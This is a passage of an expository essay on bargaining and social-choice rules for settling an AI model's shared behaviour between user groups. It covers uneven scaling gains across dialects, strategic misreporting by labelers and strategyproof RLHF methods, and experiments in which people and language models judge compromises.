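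The egalitarian solution satisfies the axiom, as do the other solutions that keep gains in a fixed ratio. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* weakens the axiom and combines it with others to characterize the rule that maximizes the sum of utilities among outcomes above the fallback. If weak Pareto optimality replaces one of those other axioms, the egalitarian solution is the only additional rule that qualifies. Both rules require comparable utilities, so even the weaker form of consistency over time is hard to combine with scale invariance.

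One compromise would be to measure gains from the original fallback and limit how much any group can lose in one release. With a limit of 10 percent, the (9, 2) model would move the Nash outcome from (6, 3) to (6.9, 2.7) at first and to (7.5, 2.5) at the next release. B would have time to adjust or look for a better compromise, but it couldn't block the change forever.

### Whether larger models help everyone equally

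These examples assume particular kinds of progress. The best evidence about actual progress comes from studies of how well larger models handle different languages and dialects.

For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), Held, Hall and colleagues trained 255 language models with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations each, using three collections of training text. They modeled the error on each kind of test text as α*F*^−β, where *F* is the amount of computing and β is the rate of improvement. The ratio of one group's error to another's then also follows a power law. If the group that starts behind has the smaller β, the ratio of its error to the other group's grows with *F*.

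They tested the models on written English from ten regions. Performance improved for every region, but the gap with US English changed at different rates across regions.

| Region | Change in the gap for ten times as much computing |
|---|---|
| Canada | narrows by 0.3 to 0.5 percent |
| Singapore | roughly constant |
| Nigeria | widens by 0.3 to 0.8 percent |
| Sri Lanka | widens by 0.5 to 0.9 percent |

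With one of the training collections, Nigeria and Singapore began within a percentage point of each other. At the largest scale, Singapore was about 2 percent behind the United States and Nigeria about 5 percent. Regions with more English speakers online improved faster, with a correlation of at least 0.82 for each training collection. The gains are therefore not spread randomly across groups, which weakens the argument that each group can expect to benefit from some releases and lose from others.

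Larger models do close some gaps. On a test of academic knowledge, models trained on the same collection were initially 29 percent worse in the humanities than in science and engineering, and ended within 5 percent. *DialectLLM* (2026) finds that smaller models tend to guess that a conversation is in a widely used dialect, such as standard American English, whatever its actual dialect. Performance improves with model size, then levels off among the largest models.

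The effect also depends on how developers scale a model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Held and coauthors that making models larger without adding data widens the gap between some varieties of English. On *Ticket-Bench* (2025), a test of AI agents in several languages, larger models performed more evenly across languages in the GPT-OSS family and in the Qwen3 models that use a mixture of experts. In the Qwen2.5, xLAM-2 and other Qwen3 models, the differences between languages grew with size. Accuracy generally rose with size, so the growing differences don't mean that performance in any language fell.

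A group can lose outright when a model of fixed size has to serve more groups. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, report 774 training experiments on multilingual models. A model trained on several languages performed worse in each than a model of the same size trained on that language alone, though the penalty was smaller for larger models. They estimate that a developer can serve four times as many languages without reducing performance in any of them by making the model 1.4 times as large and using 2.74 times as much data in total, which takes about 3.8 times as much computing.

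The developer can therefore sometimes guarantee that no group loses by using more computing instead of changing the bargaining rule. The languages also help each other, so each needs 32 percent less data than before. But this help is often one-sided. Across all pairs of languages, Longpre and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much one language helps another and how much the second helps the first.

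The implications of these results for bargaining depend on how the improvements affect the groups' options. Suppose the next generation of P, Q and R raises all of A's utilities by 50 percent and all of B's by 10 percent, while the fallback stays at (0, 0). The Nash outcome becomes (9, 3.3), the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome (9.78, 2.87) and the egalitarian outcome (3.92, 3.92). Both groups gain under every rule, although A gains proportionally more under the first two. If only A's favorite model improved, the effect would be closer to adding the (20, 0) model, and B would lose under both Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky.

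The dialect results look more like the case in which everyone improves at different rates. But they measure how well a model predicts or handles text, and speakers of Nigerian and American English don't want opposite things from it. The models of Held and colleagues were also very small by current standards. To find out whether greater capability would hurt B, a developer could train models on several compromises at each of two sizes and have the same groups rate all of them. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show whether the same loss to B gives A a larger gain in the larger models.

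## Misreporting preferences

The calculations so far have used the groups' true utilities, but a developer sees only what the groups report. Suppose B values model Q at 3 but reports 1.7, and reports its values for P and R truthfully. The Nash solution then selects about 87 percent Q and 13 percent R. B's true utility rises from 3 to 3.13, and A's falls from 6 to 5.22.

The next table shows the effects of several false reports, always in the groups' true utilities.

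| Rule | B is honest | B reports 1.7 for Q | B reports 1.5 for Q | B halves all its figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 3) | (5.22, 3.13) | (5, 2) | (6, 3) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.52, 2.61) | (5.11, 3.15) | (5, 2) | (6.52, 2.61) |
| Egalitarian | (3.43, 3.43) | (2.89, 3.52) | (2.86, 2.86) | (1.85, 3.69) |

B gains by understating how much it likes the compromise, Q, because each rule then compensates B by adding some chance of R. But if B goes too far and reports a value of 1.5 for Q, a lottery with a 60 percent chance of P and a 40 percent chance of R appears better than Q for B and equally good for A. All three rules then drop Q and mix P with R, which leaves B worse off than if it had been honest.

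The rule drops Q when B's report reaches 1.6, a threshold that depends on A's utility for Q, which B may not know. Under the Nash solution, B gains only 0.13 by reporting 1.7 if it has judged A correctly, and loses 1 if the rule drops Q. The false report is therefore worthwhile only if B thinks the risk is below about 12 percent. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, B would accept a risk of up to 47 percent. Small exaggerations also work better under that solution, because any report between 1.6 and 3 helps B, whereas the Nash solution doesn't change until B reports less than 2.

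Under the egalitarian solution, B can gain by halving all its figures, without knowing anything about A. This helps B in the same way that hasty answers did in the earlier example. It has no effect under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which are scale-invariant. If A halves its figures too, the outcome returns to (3.43, 3.43), and each group then has a reason to shrink its figures further. Under the plain sum, the groups would inflate their figures instead.

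B can also do this when the developer learns rewards from comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, honest members of B choose Q over P 95 percent of the time and R over Q 73 percent of the time. To appear to value Q at 1.7, they would need to choose Q over P 85 percent of the time and R over Q 91 percent of the time. The developer could not detect the change from the answers, since a group that really valued Q at 1.7 would answer the same way.

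A group can gain even more by misreporting its fallback. If B pretends that its fallback is worth 3.5, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give B 3.75 and A 1.5. A developer who asks groups how well they would do without an agreement should therefore look for independent evidence.

### When both groups misreport

A has the same incentive as B. If A reports 4 for Q instead of 6 and B is honest, the Nash solution mixes in some of P. The next table shows the outcomes when one or both groups misreport.

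| | B is honest | B reports 1.7 for Q |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | (6, 3) | (5.22, 3.13) |
| A reports 4 for Q | (6.67, 2.5) | (5, 2) |

Each group would like to be the only one to misreport. If both do, the compromise, Q, looks worse than a coin toss between P and R, and both groups end up worse off than with Q. They can also get stuck there, because if both report that Q is worthless to them, neither can benefit by changing only its own report.

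### The advantage of seeming willing to gamble

Economists usually describe this kind of misreport in terms of risk aversion. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a lottery with the same average, and has a concave utility function, which gets flatter as the amount grows. B truly finds Q as good as a 75 percent chance of R and a 25 percent chance of P. By reporting 1.7, B claims that a 42.5 percent chance of R, with P otherwise, would be as good as Q, so it seems more willing to gamble than it is.

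In 1981, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that a party to a two-person negotiation does better under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if its opponent becomes more risk averse but still ranks sure outcomes the same way. Kıbrıs illustrates this with the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff between 0 and 1. The candidate wants a high tariff and the Union a low one, and both get 0 if the talks fail. If both utilities are linear, both solutions give a tariff of 0.5. If the candidate's utility is instead the square root of the tariff, it is keener to avoid ending up with nothing and settles for a lower tariff, 0.33 under the Nash solution and 0.38 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

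A risk-averse candidate should therefore claim a linear utility. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analyzed this incentive under the Nash solution. They assumed that everyone knows how each party ranks the sure outcomes and that the parties may report only concave utilities. Each party then does best to report the least concave utility that fits its ranking, whatever the other reports. If the parties are dividing a single good, both report linear utilities and each gets half.

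The outcome then reflects what the parties want but not how they feel about risk. This may be fairer than the outcome of honest reporting, since it is hard to see why a timid party deserves less. But the result depends on limiting what the parties may report. A and B have no such limit when they rate three models, and only the danger of losing Q restrains them.

### What survives in equilibrium

The parties can also misstate which goods they want. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who divide several goods and may report any increasing, concave utility function. He shows that, for a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, any competitive division (with equal budgets and market prices, as before) based on the people's *true* preferences is an equilibrium outcome. (In Sobel's version, nobody can buy more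 of a good than exists.)

In the earlier example with two topics, control of the topics is worth 8 and 2 to A, and 1 and 3 to B. Suppose both groups falsely report that the topics are equally valuable. The rule guarantees B half of its reported best possible gain, which is one topic's worth of control, so A can get at most one topic's worth. A's best choice is the first topic. By the same reasoning, B's best choice is the second, so the outcome is (8, 3). The true preferences still determine the outcome despite the false reports, because each group also says which division it wants when several are equally good according to the reports.

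This result is reassuring, but it doesn't cover every equilibrium. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs 2002) notes that the outcome after misreporting may not even be Pareto optimal. Sobel's equilibria use linear reports, so a planner could require everyone to report linear utilities. With two people, every equilibrium would then be a competitive division. Kıbrıs extends this to larger groups if everyone prefers having some of every good to missing one of them.

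A shared assistant is more like a public good, since everyone gets the same model. Kıbrıs also studies parties who decide how much of a public good to produce and how to divide the cost. Under a similar condition on preferences, equilibria in linear reports lead to an efficient result. Each party pays its own price per unit, and at those prices all want the same quantity. Without the condition, two parties may both claim to value the good so little that nobody produces it, even though both would gain from it. Neither changes its report because it would have to cover the rest of the cost. A and B face the same problem when both say that Q is worthless. They also have no private good to pay each other with, so they can't reach the efficient result in Kıbrıs's model.

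### Strategic labelers

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines the same incentive in the training of AI systems. Each labeler compares pairs of responses, and the developer uses the answers to estimate how much weight that labeler gives to each of several known features. A labeler can answer as if their weights were different. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can do better by answering dishonestly, whatever the other labelers do.

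In one of their examples, response *a* has 0.5 units of each of two features, and response *b* has 0.75 units of the first and none of the second. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second. The sum of rewards is 1 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*, so a developer who maximizes the sum chooses *a*. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, their reported reward for *a* drops to 0. The sum for *a* is then only 0.5, so the developer chooses *b*. Labeler 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

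The sum in this example is the version of Zhong and colleagues' method that Kleine Buening and colleagues call Pessimistic Social Welfare. Its caution about uncertain rewards protects against errors in the estimates but not against deliberate misreports, because with enough data a false set of weights looks as certain as a true one. A similar misreport also works against MaxMin-RLHF. Labeler 1 would gain from its false report under the Nash solution too. With lotteries and a fallback of 0, the report would lead to a coin toss between *a* and *b*, which raises the labeler's true reward to 0.625.

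A single labeler can do far more damage in the worst case. Suppose one labeler slightly prefers response *b* and all the others weakly prefer *a*. Response *b* also scores high on a third feature that nobody cares about. The first labeler can outweigh all the others combined by claiming to care about that feature as strongly as the method allows. The others then lose everything, even though the first labeler gains almost nothing.

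This case depends on comparing the sizes of rewards. Under the Nash solution with *k* labelers and a fallback of 0, the developer would choose *b* with probability 1/*k* whether the first labeler was honest or exaggerated. Scale invariance therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate here, but it doesn't stop a labeler from misstating how the options compare, as B did with Q.

### The cost of a strategyproof method

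Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* labelers, any strategyproof method (one that gives no labeler a reason to lie) achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total reward in the worst case, however much data it has. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all value the same compromise at 0.99. The compromise has a total reward of 9.9. If a developer picks a labeler at random and uses that labeler's favorite, nobody has a reason to lie, but the total reward is only about 1.

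The proof turns any such training method into a voting rule and applies Allan Gibbard's theorem that a strategyproof voting rule that may use lotteries must be a combination of rules that follow one fixed voter and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options. When there are many possible compromises, such a rule rarely chooses the right one.

In the running example, picking a group at random and giving it its favorite model gives the groups expected utilities of (5, 2). Each group gets 1 less than it would under the Nash solution with honest reporting. Each also gets less than it would under the Nash solution if only the other group misreported by the amounts in the table above. It would be unwise to accept these losses without evidence that strategic reports are common.

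### Taking the median

To avoid the worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues add the assumption that the developer can adjust each feature of the system's behavior independently of the others. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each labeler's weights and uses the median weight for each feature. It allows for uncertainty by scoring each policy in the least favorable plausible case.

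The median makes exaggeration useless. A labeler who wants more warnings can report a weight of 1 or 100, but both are on the same side of the median. If the majority want fewer warnings, neither report changes the result. When the developer knows the reported weights exactly, the method is strategyproof. When it has to estimate them from *n* comparisons per labeler, the most a labeler can gain by misreporting is, with probability at least 1 − δ, a constant times

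κ √[(*d* + log(*k*/δ)) / *n*],

where *d* is the number of features and κ is larger when the labeler's comparisons say little about some of the policies the developer might choose. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the possible gain.

They also bound how far the chosen policy falls short of the largest average reward. One part of the bound is proportional to 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of labelers. The other part is proportional to *k*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each labeler answers, so keeping it the same with twice as many labelers takes about four times as many comparisons from each.

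The part that shrinks with more labelers relies on the median approaching the average, which doesn't always happen. Suppose 60 percent of people give a feature a weight of −1 and 40 percent give it a weight of 4. The average is 1 but the median is −1, however many people the developer asks. The method would then minimize a feature that raises the average reward. The guarantee is therefore convincing only when preferences are spread fairly evenly around the average.

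The assumption that features are independent is also hard to satisfy. It could hold for separate topics, each of which the assistant can either discuss or avoid, but not for responses to a single question, because the assistant can't both answer freely and decline. Even where the assumption holds, the method gets honest answers by in effect taking a majority vote on each feature, which gives up much of what bargaining was meant to protect. A minority that cares intensely about one topic could lose on that topic and every other, and end up below its fallback.

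Later work has acknowledged the problem more than solved it. Zhong and colleagues, whose guarantees depend on honest feedback, now cite Kleine Buening and colleagues on this limitation. In their 2026 survey, Cai and colleagues list several other studies of strategic reporting, including some on truthful mechanisms and on how to weight labelers. They conclude that aligning a system with conflicting preferences is partly a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules that give people good reason to be honest.

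### Payments and discarded value

The standard way to get honest reports is to charge each group for the loss it causes the others. Suppose, as in the earlier example with money, that a unit of utility is worth $1,000 to A and $3,000 to B. Q then has the largest total value, $15,000. Without B, the developer would choose P and A would get $10,000 instead of $6,000, so B pays $4,000. Without A, B would get $12,000 instead of $9,000, so A pays $3,000. A false report can change a group's payment only by changing which model the developer chooses, and the group must then pay for the other's full loss.

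The developer can't simply return the $7,000 to the groups, because a refund that depended on their reports could bring back the incentive to misreport. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several proposals for such payments in AI training but consider them often impractical. Most users of a shared assistant would also not expect to be charged for reporting their preferences.

Richard Cole, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Gagan Goel found a way to replace the payments with discarded goods. Their partial allocation mechanism finds the division with the largest product of utilities, then gives each person only a fraction of their share. The fraction is the product of the other people's utilities divided by what that product would have been without this person. Person *i* therefore ends up with

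(product of everyone's utilities) / (product of the others' utilities if *i* were absent).

*i*'s report cannot change the denominator of this fraction. The mechanism maximizes the numerator, so *i* does best by reporting their true utilities so that it maximizes the true product. Each person keeps at least 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the value of their original share.

If we could apply this to A and B, A would keep 3/4 of its 6, or 4.5, and B would keep 6/10 of its 3, or 1.8. A coin toss between P and R is also strategyproof and is worth (5, 2), so both would be better off with it. Discarding value beats the coin toss only when the compromise is very good. For example, if Q were worth (9, 3.6), each group would keep 81 percent of its best possible gain.

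A more basic problem is that an assistant's behavior can't be withheld from one group at a time. A developer who divides computing time can leave some of A's share unused without affecting B. But B's benefit from Q is that the assistant answers with warnings when *anyone* asks. To take part of that away from B, the developer would have to make the assistant answer more freely, which A would like. Withdrawing the assistant some of the time would reduce both groups' gains by the same proportion, but the mechanism requires a different fraction for each. The mechanism is better suited to dividing computing or annotation budgets than to choosing a shared policy.

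### Games that test the reports

The developer can instead set up a game in which a false claim can be challenged, which requires neither payments nor discarded goods. Peitler designed such a game for the relative utilitarian rule, which selects Q in the running example. Each party proposes an option and states, for every party, the share of that party's best possible gain that the option would provide. If all the proposals are identical, the developer adopts the option.

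If two different proposals have equal totals of claimed shares, everyone gets the fallback. If the totals differ, the parties decide in turn whether to accept the proposal with the larger total, starting with those who proposed something else. A party that rejects it gets to choose any option with a probability equal to that party's own claimed share. With the remaining probability, everyone gets the fallback.

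Suppose A proposes Q with the true shares of 60 and 75 percent. B could propose R and claim that it gives A 40 percent and B 100 percent, which is a larger total than Q's. But A would reject R, because a 40 percent chance of choosing P is worth 4 to A, while R is worth nothing. B would then get 0 instead of the 3 it would get by agreeing to Q. An inflated claim always gives some party a reason to reject the proposal.

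Peitler proves that the equilibrium outcomes of the game are exactly the options that maximize the sum of shares and leave every party better off than the fallback, provided such an option exists. His proof also assumes that each party has a favorite option that leaves everyone else at the fallback, as P and R do. Earlier, in 1984, Hervé Moulin designed a game for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in which the parties also approve a proposal one after another.

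Both games assume that the parties, unlike the developer, know each other's utilities, which is demanding for large groups of users. If both groups proposed the same model, Q, but A overestimated B's share as 80 percent while B used the correct figures, A's proposal would have the larger total and go to the test. B would reject it, because an 80 percent chance of choosing R is worth 3.2 to B, and A would get nothing.

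The developer must also be willing to follow through on a rejection, even if that means deploying P or withdrawing the assistant. A company might do this for a minor setting but is unlikely to do it for its main product. These games could work for a few well-informed organizations that negotiate repeatedly, but they are not a practical way to survey the public.

### Behavior and large numbers

A developer could rely less on what people say and more on what they do, such as which model they choose for themselves and whether they keep using it. To misreport their preferences, people would then have to choose something they like less. Suppose the developer lets individual members of B choose between Q for a month and a coin toss between R and P. Someone who wanted to make Q look like 1.7 would have to take the coin toss, worth 2, over Q, worth 3. Few people would do that for a tiny influence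 on the shared model.

Such choices show only what people want from their *own* assistant. Members of B may object mainly to the answers that other people get, and if they never ask about the subject themselves, nothing they do would show this. People who know that the developer is watching may also change what they do, especially when pressing a button or leaving a bad rating takes little effort.

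Having many reporters also limits the effect of misreporting, provided that nobody has unlimited influence. If B has 100 members and the developer averages their utilities on a common scale, one person who reports 0 for Q lowers the average from 3 to 2.97. The Nash outcome doesn't change until more than a third of B's members do this. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome changes with the first false report, but B gains only about 0.02. Under a rule that gives priority to the worst-off person, one false report can be enough, as can one fake account.

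Having many respondents doesn't protect against an organized campaign. An advocacy group that tells its members how to answer can act as a single party, and answering takes each member only a few minutes. The developer can make this harder by choosing respondents at random instead of accepting volunteers, and by asking about options whose place in the final menu respondents can't predict. It can also compare the answers with choices that had real consequences for the people who made them. For a shared assistant, these measures seem more useful than a strategyproof rule, because they don't require payments or throwing away goods, and they still allow a compromise like Q.

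## What people and AI systems choose in experiments

Experimenters have tested the axioms by watching people bargain for money. In an early test, Nydegger and Owen, in *Two-Person Bargaining* (1974), put 60 male students in pairs and offered each pair money if they could agree on how to divide it. Ten pairs took part in each of three versions. The amounts below are in cents, with player 1's first.

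| What the pair divided | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | All ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dollar | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| a dollar, with at most 60 cents for player 1 | 50, 50 | 37.5, 62.5 | 50, 50 |
| 60 chips, worth 2 cents each to player 1 and 1 cent to player 2 | 60, 30 | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

The second version supports independence of irrelevant alternatives, since the cap removed only divisions that nobody had chosen without it. The third version is the first in different units, so a scale-invariant rule must give each player 30 chips. Every pair instead gave 20 chips to player 1 and 40 to player 2.

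A habit of splitting money equally would produce all three results, so the second version is weak evidence for independence. The third version is a questionable test of scale invariance because it treats cents as utilities. If a student dislikes getting more or less than the other person, his utility depends on both amounts, and the Nash solution might select an equal split.

### Equal money or equal chips

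In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982), Roth and Malouf describe their 1979 experiment, which removed another source of doubt, people's attitudes to risk. Pairs divided 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1 percent chance of winning that player's own prize. Since a player would win either the prize or nothing, the chance of winning measured the player's utility, however cautious the player was. Changing the size of a prize therefore changed only the unit in which that utility was measured. The players exchanged messages anonymously through separate computer terminals.

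The next table shows how many more tickets player 1 received than player 2, on average. When player 1's prize was $1.25 and player 2's was $3.75, a lead of 50 tickets would have equalized their expected winnings.

| What each player knew | Both prizes $1 | Prizes of $1.25 and $3.75 |
|---|---|---|
| both prizes (11 pairs) | 0 | 34.6 |
| only their own prize (8 pairs) | 0 | −2.5 |

Players who knew both prizes moved most of the way towards equal money. Those who knew only their own prize divided the tickets almost equally, as a scale-invariant rule requires. This could have meant that people obey scale invariance when they cannot compare their winnings, or that they equalize whatever they can both see, which in this case was tickets.

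A second experiment, with 46 pairs, supported the latter explanation. In some games player 1 could get up to 150 chips and player 2 up to 75, and player 1 gave up two chips for each chip player 2 got. A symmetric, scale-invariant rule would give player 1 75 chips and player 2 37.5. But scale invariance failed even when players knew the cash value only of their own chips and so couldn't compare payoffs in money. Most pairs took 50 chips each, and player 1 got between 2 and 7 more chips than player 2 on average.

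Groups A and B have no common unit for comparing their gains, so they might equalize something visible but unimportant, such as the number of conversations that follow each group's favorite model. Using P in half of all conversations and R in the other half could leave both groups worse off than Q would. They would probably notice this, since 93 percent of agreements in the chip experiment were Pareto optimal.

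People also seem unwilling to waste gains for the sake of equality. In another game that Roth and Malouf report, player 1 could receive up to 60 tickets and player 2 up to 30, and neither player's tickets reduced the other's. Strict equality would give each player 30. Of 19 pairs, 17 chose the full 60 and 30, and one chose 30 each. The developer faces the same choice when only Q is available.

In a related game, the players could share up to 90 tickets, with at most 40 for player 2. Ten of 19 pairs chose 50 for player 1 and 40 for player 2, one chose 40 each, four chose something else and four failed to agree. The Nash solution and leximin both select 50 and 40, so the game doesn't distinguish them. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give about 62 and 28, which no pair chose.

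### Hens, taxes and fallbacks

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested more of the axioms with 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all students. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned the participants real cash. They could chat and make offers freely. Participants played up to 12 rounds, each with a new partner. Across rounds, the experimenters varied the number of eggs a hen laid, the taxes on high production, and the number of hens each participant would keep if the pair didn't agree.

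Pairs reached an agreement 86 percent of the time, and 99 percent of those agreements allocated all the hens. In the one round where both participants were in the same position, 94 of 105 pairs split the hens equally. These results fit Pareto optimality and symmetry. Scale invariance failed again, because participants received about 16 fewer hens when each of their hens laid one more egg.

The taxes tested the other axioms. When a tax affected only divisions people weren't choosing anyway, it made little difference, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. When a tax made the usual agreement impossible, the taxed participant earned about 11 units less and the other about 10 more. Navarro and Veszteg count this in favor of individual monotonicity. But the partner's gain is evidence against strong monotonicity, under which nobody should benefit when the feasible set shrinks.

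The fallback mattered much less than the theory implies. When a pair divides a fixed number of hens without taxes, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give a participant half a hen more for each extra hen in their fallback. In most rounds, the actual increase was a tenth of a hen or less. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) describes this weak response as a recurring puzzle in bargaining experiments.

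Some participants accepted less than their fallback. In one round, a participant could earn 180 units by refusing every offer, but only 100 if everyone earned the same. In that round, 68 percent of agreements in Paris and 38 percent in Tokyo left someone below their fallback. Many people gave up money to avoid a very unequal result, which violates individual rationality, the assumption that no one accepts less than their fallback. Bargaining theorists usually consider this assumption too obvious to need testing.

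On average, the "deal-me-out" rule came closest to the agreements. It gives both parties equal payoffs unless that would leave one of them below its fallback, in which case that party gets exactly its fallback and the other gets the rest. In the running example, raising B's fallback to 2.5 would leave the equal outcome at (3.43, 3.43), and raising it to 3.6 would lead to (2.4, 3.6). The fallback is only a floor under this rule, as in the earlier suggestion for a developer who arbitrates. The experiment is some evidence that people would find that arrangement natural.

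Some pairs also failed to agree because participants wanted equal earnings. The odds of an agreement were about 40 percent lower when equal earnings would have left someone with less than their fallback. In 64 percent of the pairs that failed to agree, the participant with the weaker fallback refused to earn less than the other, even when the offer was better than no deal.

In a newer experiment, *On welfarism and scale invariance* (2025), Navarro and Veszteg again varied what the two sides knew about each other. Their conference abstract *On scale invariance*, which describes a similar design, reports results that help to reconcile the earlier findings. Scale invariance held when the relevant information was private and the change of scale affected only the best and worst possible payoffs, but it failed when the change affected the units in between.

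This research is good evidence that people compare gains whenever they can, so a developer who uses a scale-invariant rule should expect the groups to compare gains anyway. It is much weaker evidence about what groups would accept in a dispute over AI behavior. Participants in Paris earned an average of about 11 euros from a session of bargaining, plus a fixed fee, and could divide hens almost exactly as they liked. A representative of A would have to answer to other members and might see the dispute as a matter of principle. Someone who gives up a few euros for equality might not give up a strongly held view about what an assistant should say.

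### What people judge to be fair

For *On Dividing Justly* (1984), Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel surveyed people about fairness without having them bargain. Respondents divided 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two people. In one version, the first person got 100 milligrams of a needed vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while the second got 50 from either fruit. Most respondents gave the first person 8 grapefruit and the second everything else, so that each got 800 milligrams. In another version, the same numbers described how much each person liked the fruit. Far fewer respondents equalized the benefits in that version, and more gave all the grapefruit to the first person and all the avocados to the second.

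If the fallback is getting no fruit, the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions select the first division, while the Nash solution and the plain sum of utilities select the second. Respondents therefore switched rules even though the utilities were the same. This supports John Roemer's objection that utilities leave out information that matters to justice. A developer might reasonably use one rule for questions about medicines and another for questions about tone.

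In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) directly compared the Nash product with the plain sum. They asked American adults on a crowdwork site to imagine advising a local health department on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. Each proposal would shorten waits or journeys, lengthen lives, or lower the cost of a medical visit. In one scenario, the proposals lowered the cost by the following dollar amounts.

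| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the highest sum and proposal three has the highest Nash product. Participants chose the "best compromise" using a chart that showed the sums as areas, a chart that showed the products as volumes, both charts, or no chart. Each condition had 102 participants. For scenarios where the rules disagreed, the next table gives the percentage of the 216 answers in each condition that matched each rule.

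| Charts | Nash product | Sum | Remaining proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| areas | 76 | 12 | 12 |
| volumes | 67 | 18 | 15 |
| both | 73 | 11 | 16 |
| none | 54 | 17 | 29 |

More people chose the proposal with the highest Nash product than the one with the highest sum, even when the chart made the highest-sum proposal look largest. Many people seem to have struggled with the numbers when they had no chart, since only 42 percent chose the best proposal in scenarios where it had both the highest product and the highest sum, compared with 64 to 76 percent of people who saw charts.

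This is strong evidence against the plain sum as an account of what people call a good compromise, but these scenarios are a weaker test of the Nash product. Every outcome was 1, 51 or 101. With those numbers and groups of equal size, the sum and the Nash product can strictly disagree only if one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, while another gives every group 51. Someone who just wanted equality, or wanted no group to end up with almost nothing, would also choose the second proposal. The word "compromise" may have encouraged that choice too.

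Moore and colleagues found the same preference in scenarios with randomly chosen outcomes between 1 and 101. Participants also preferred the Nash product to a rule that maximizes the smallest outcome, and to sums with various penalties for inequality, so a liking for equality doesn't fully explain this preference. The researchers did not test the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Participants judged other people's gains and had nothing at stake themselves.

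The choice between the product and the sum often makes no difference. Moore and colleagues estimated that the two rules disagree in about 15 percent of cases in one dataset of moral dilemmas, and in 1 percent or fewer in two other datasets. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers turned the data into utilities.

A developer can learn from such surveys which rule people will accept without much persuasion, but not whether the rule is fair. Most respondents might overlook a problem that affects only a few people, and a rule that sounds reasonable in a short scenario may have consequences they would reject. People may also approve of a rule because they are used to it. In *Focal points and bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) conditioned participants to use one of four bargaining solutions and then studied whether the habit lasted. According to Moore and colleagues,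 participants were harder to steer towards the sum than towards the other solutions.

### Language models as judges

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to several language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 performed best. When the rules disagreed, it chose the Nash product's proposal even more often than people did. When both rules favored the same proposal and the outcomes were all 1, 51 or 101, it did better than random guessing only if it was given a description of the Nash product. When the outcomes were more varied, it did better than guessing in every condition. Smaller models were closer to chance throughout.

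*Perceptions of Compromise* (Moore, Levine and Choi, 2024), a shorter account by the same researchers, concludes that people and capable models both prefer the contractualist approach, which this research represents with the Nash product. The longer paper emphasizes the mismatch in the simpler scenarios. Both descriptions are accurate, but a model that often misses the option both rules favor is not a reliable judge of compromises. The models tested are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

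A developer might also want a model to predict how real groups would bargain. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this use with 120 pairs of models in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. Each pair had a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to give answers people approve of. The researchers compared the models' predictions with 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 usable comparisons, including 75 of 79 for a game of alternating offers.

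The further-trained models predicted choices in one-round games better, by about four to one. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training on approval moves a model's predictions towards how people are supposed to behave and away from retaliation and other responses to what has already happened. A chat model could therefore make a negotiation between A and B look smoother than it would be. This matters less if the developer wants to know what idealized bargainers would agree to, but they should not present the answer as a forecast.

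### Agents that follow different rules

Two groups that both want a fair agreement may still fail to reach one because they have different rules in mind. Stastny and colleagues studied this problem with AI agents that developers train separately and then deploy together. One of their games is a repeated version of the earlier choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2). An agent trained to maximize the sum aims for (4, 1), while one trained to avoid inequality aims for (2, 2). Neither is trying to exploit the other, but they choose differently and so get (0, 0).

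In a more complex game, a red agent and a blue agent moved around a grid collecting coins. They could collect some coins only by working together, and these coins benefited one agent more than the other. Each agent could also collect coins of its own color alone. Always collecting the shared coins gave the largest total reward. A rule that penalized inequality let the disadvantaged agent sometimes collect a coin of its own color.

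Each agent learned to cooperate under its assigned rule and to punish a partner that stopped cooperating. The researchers scored each pair from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best result under either rule.

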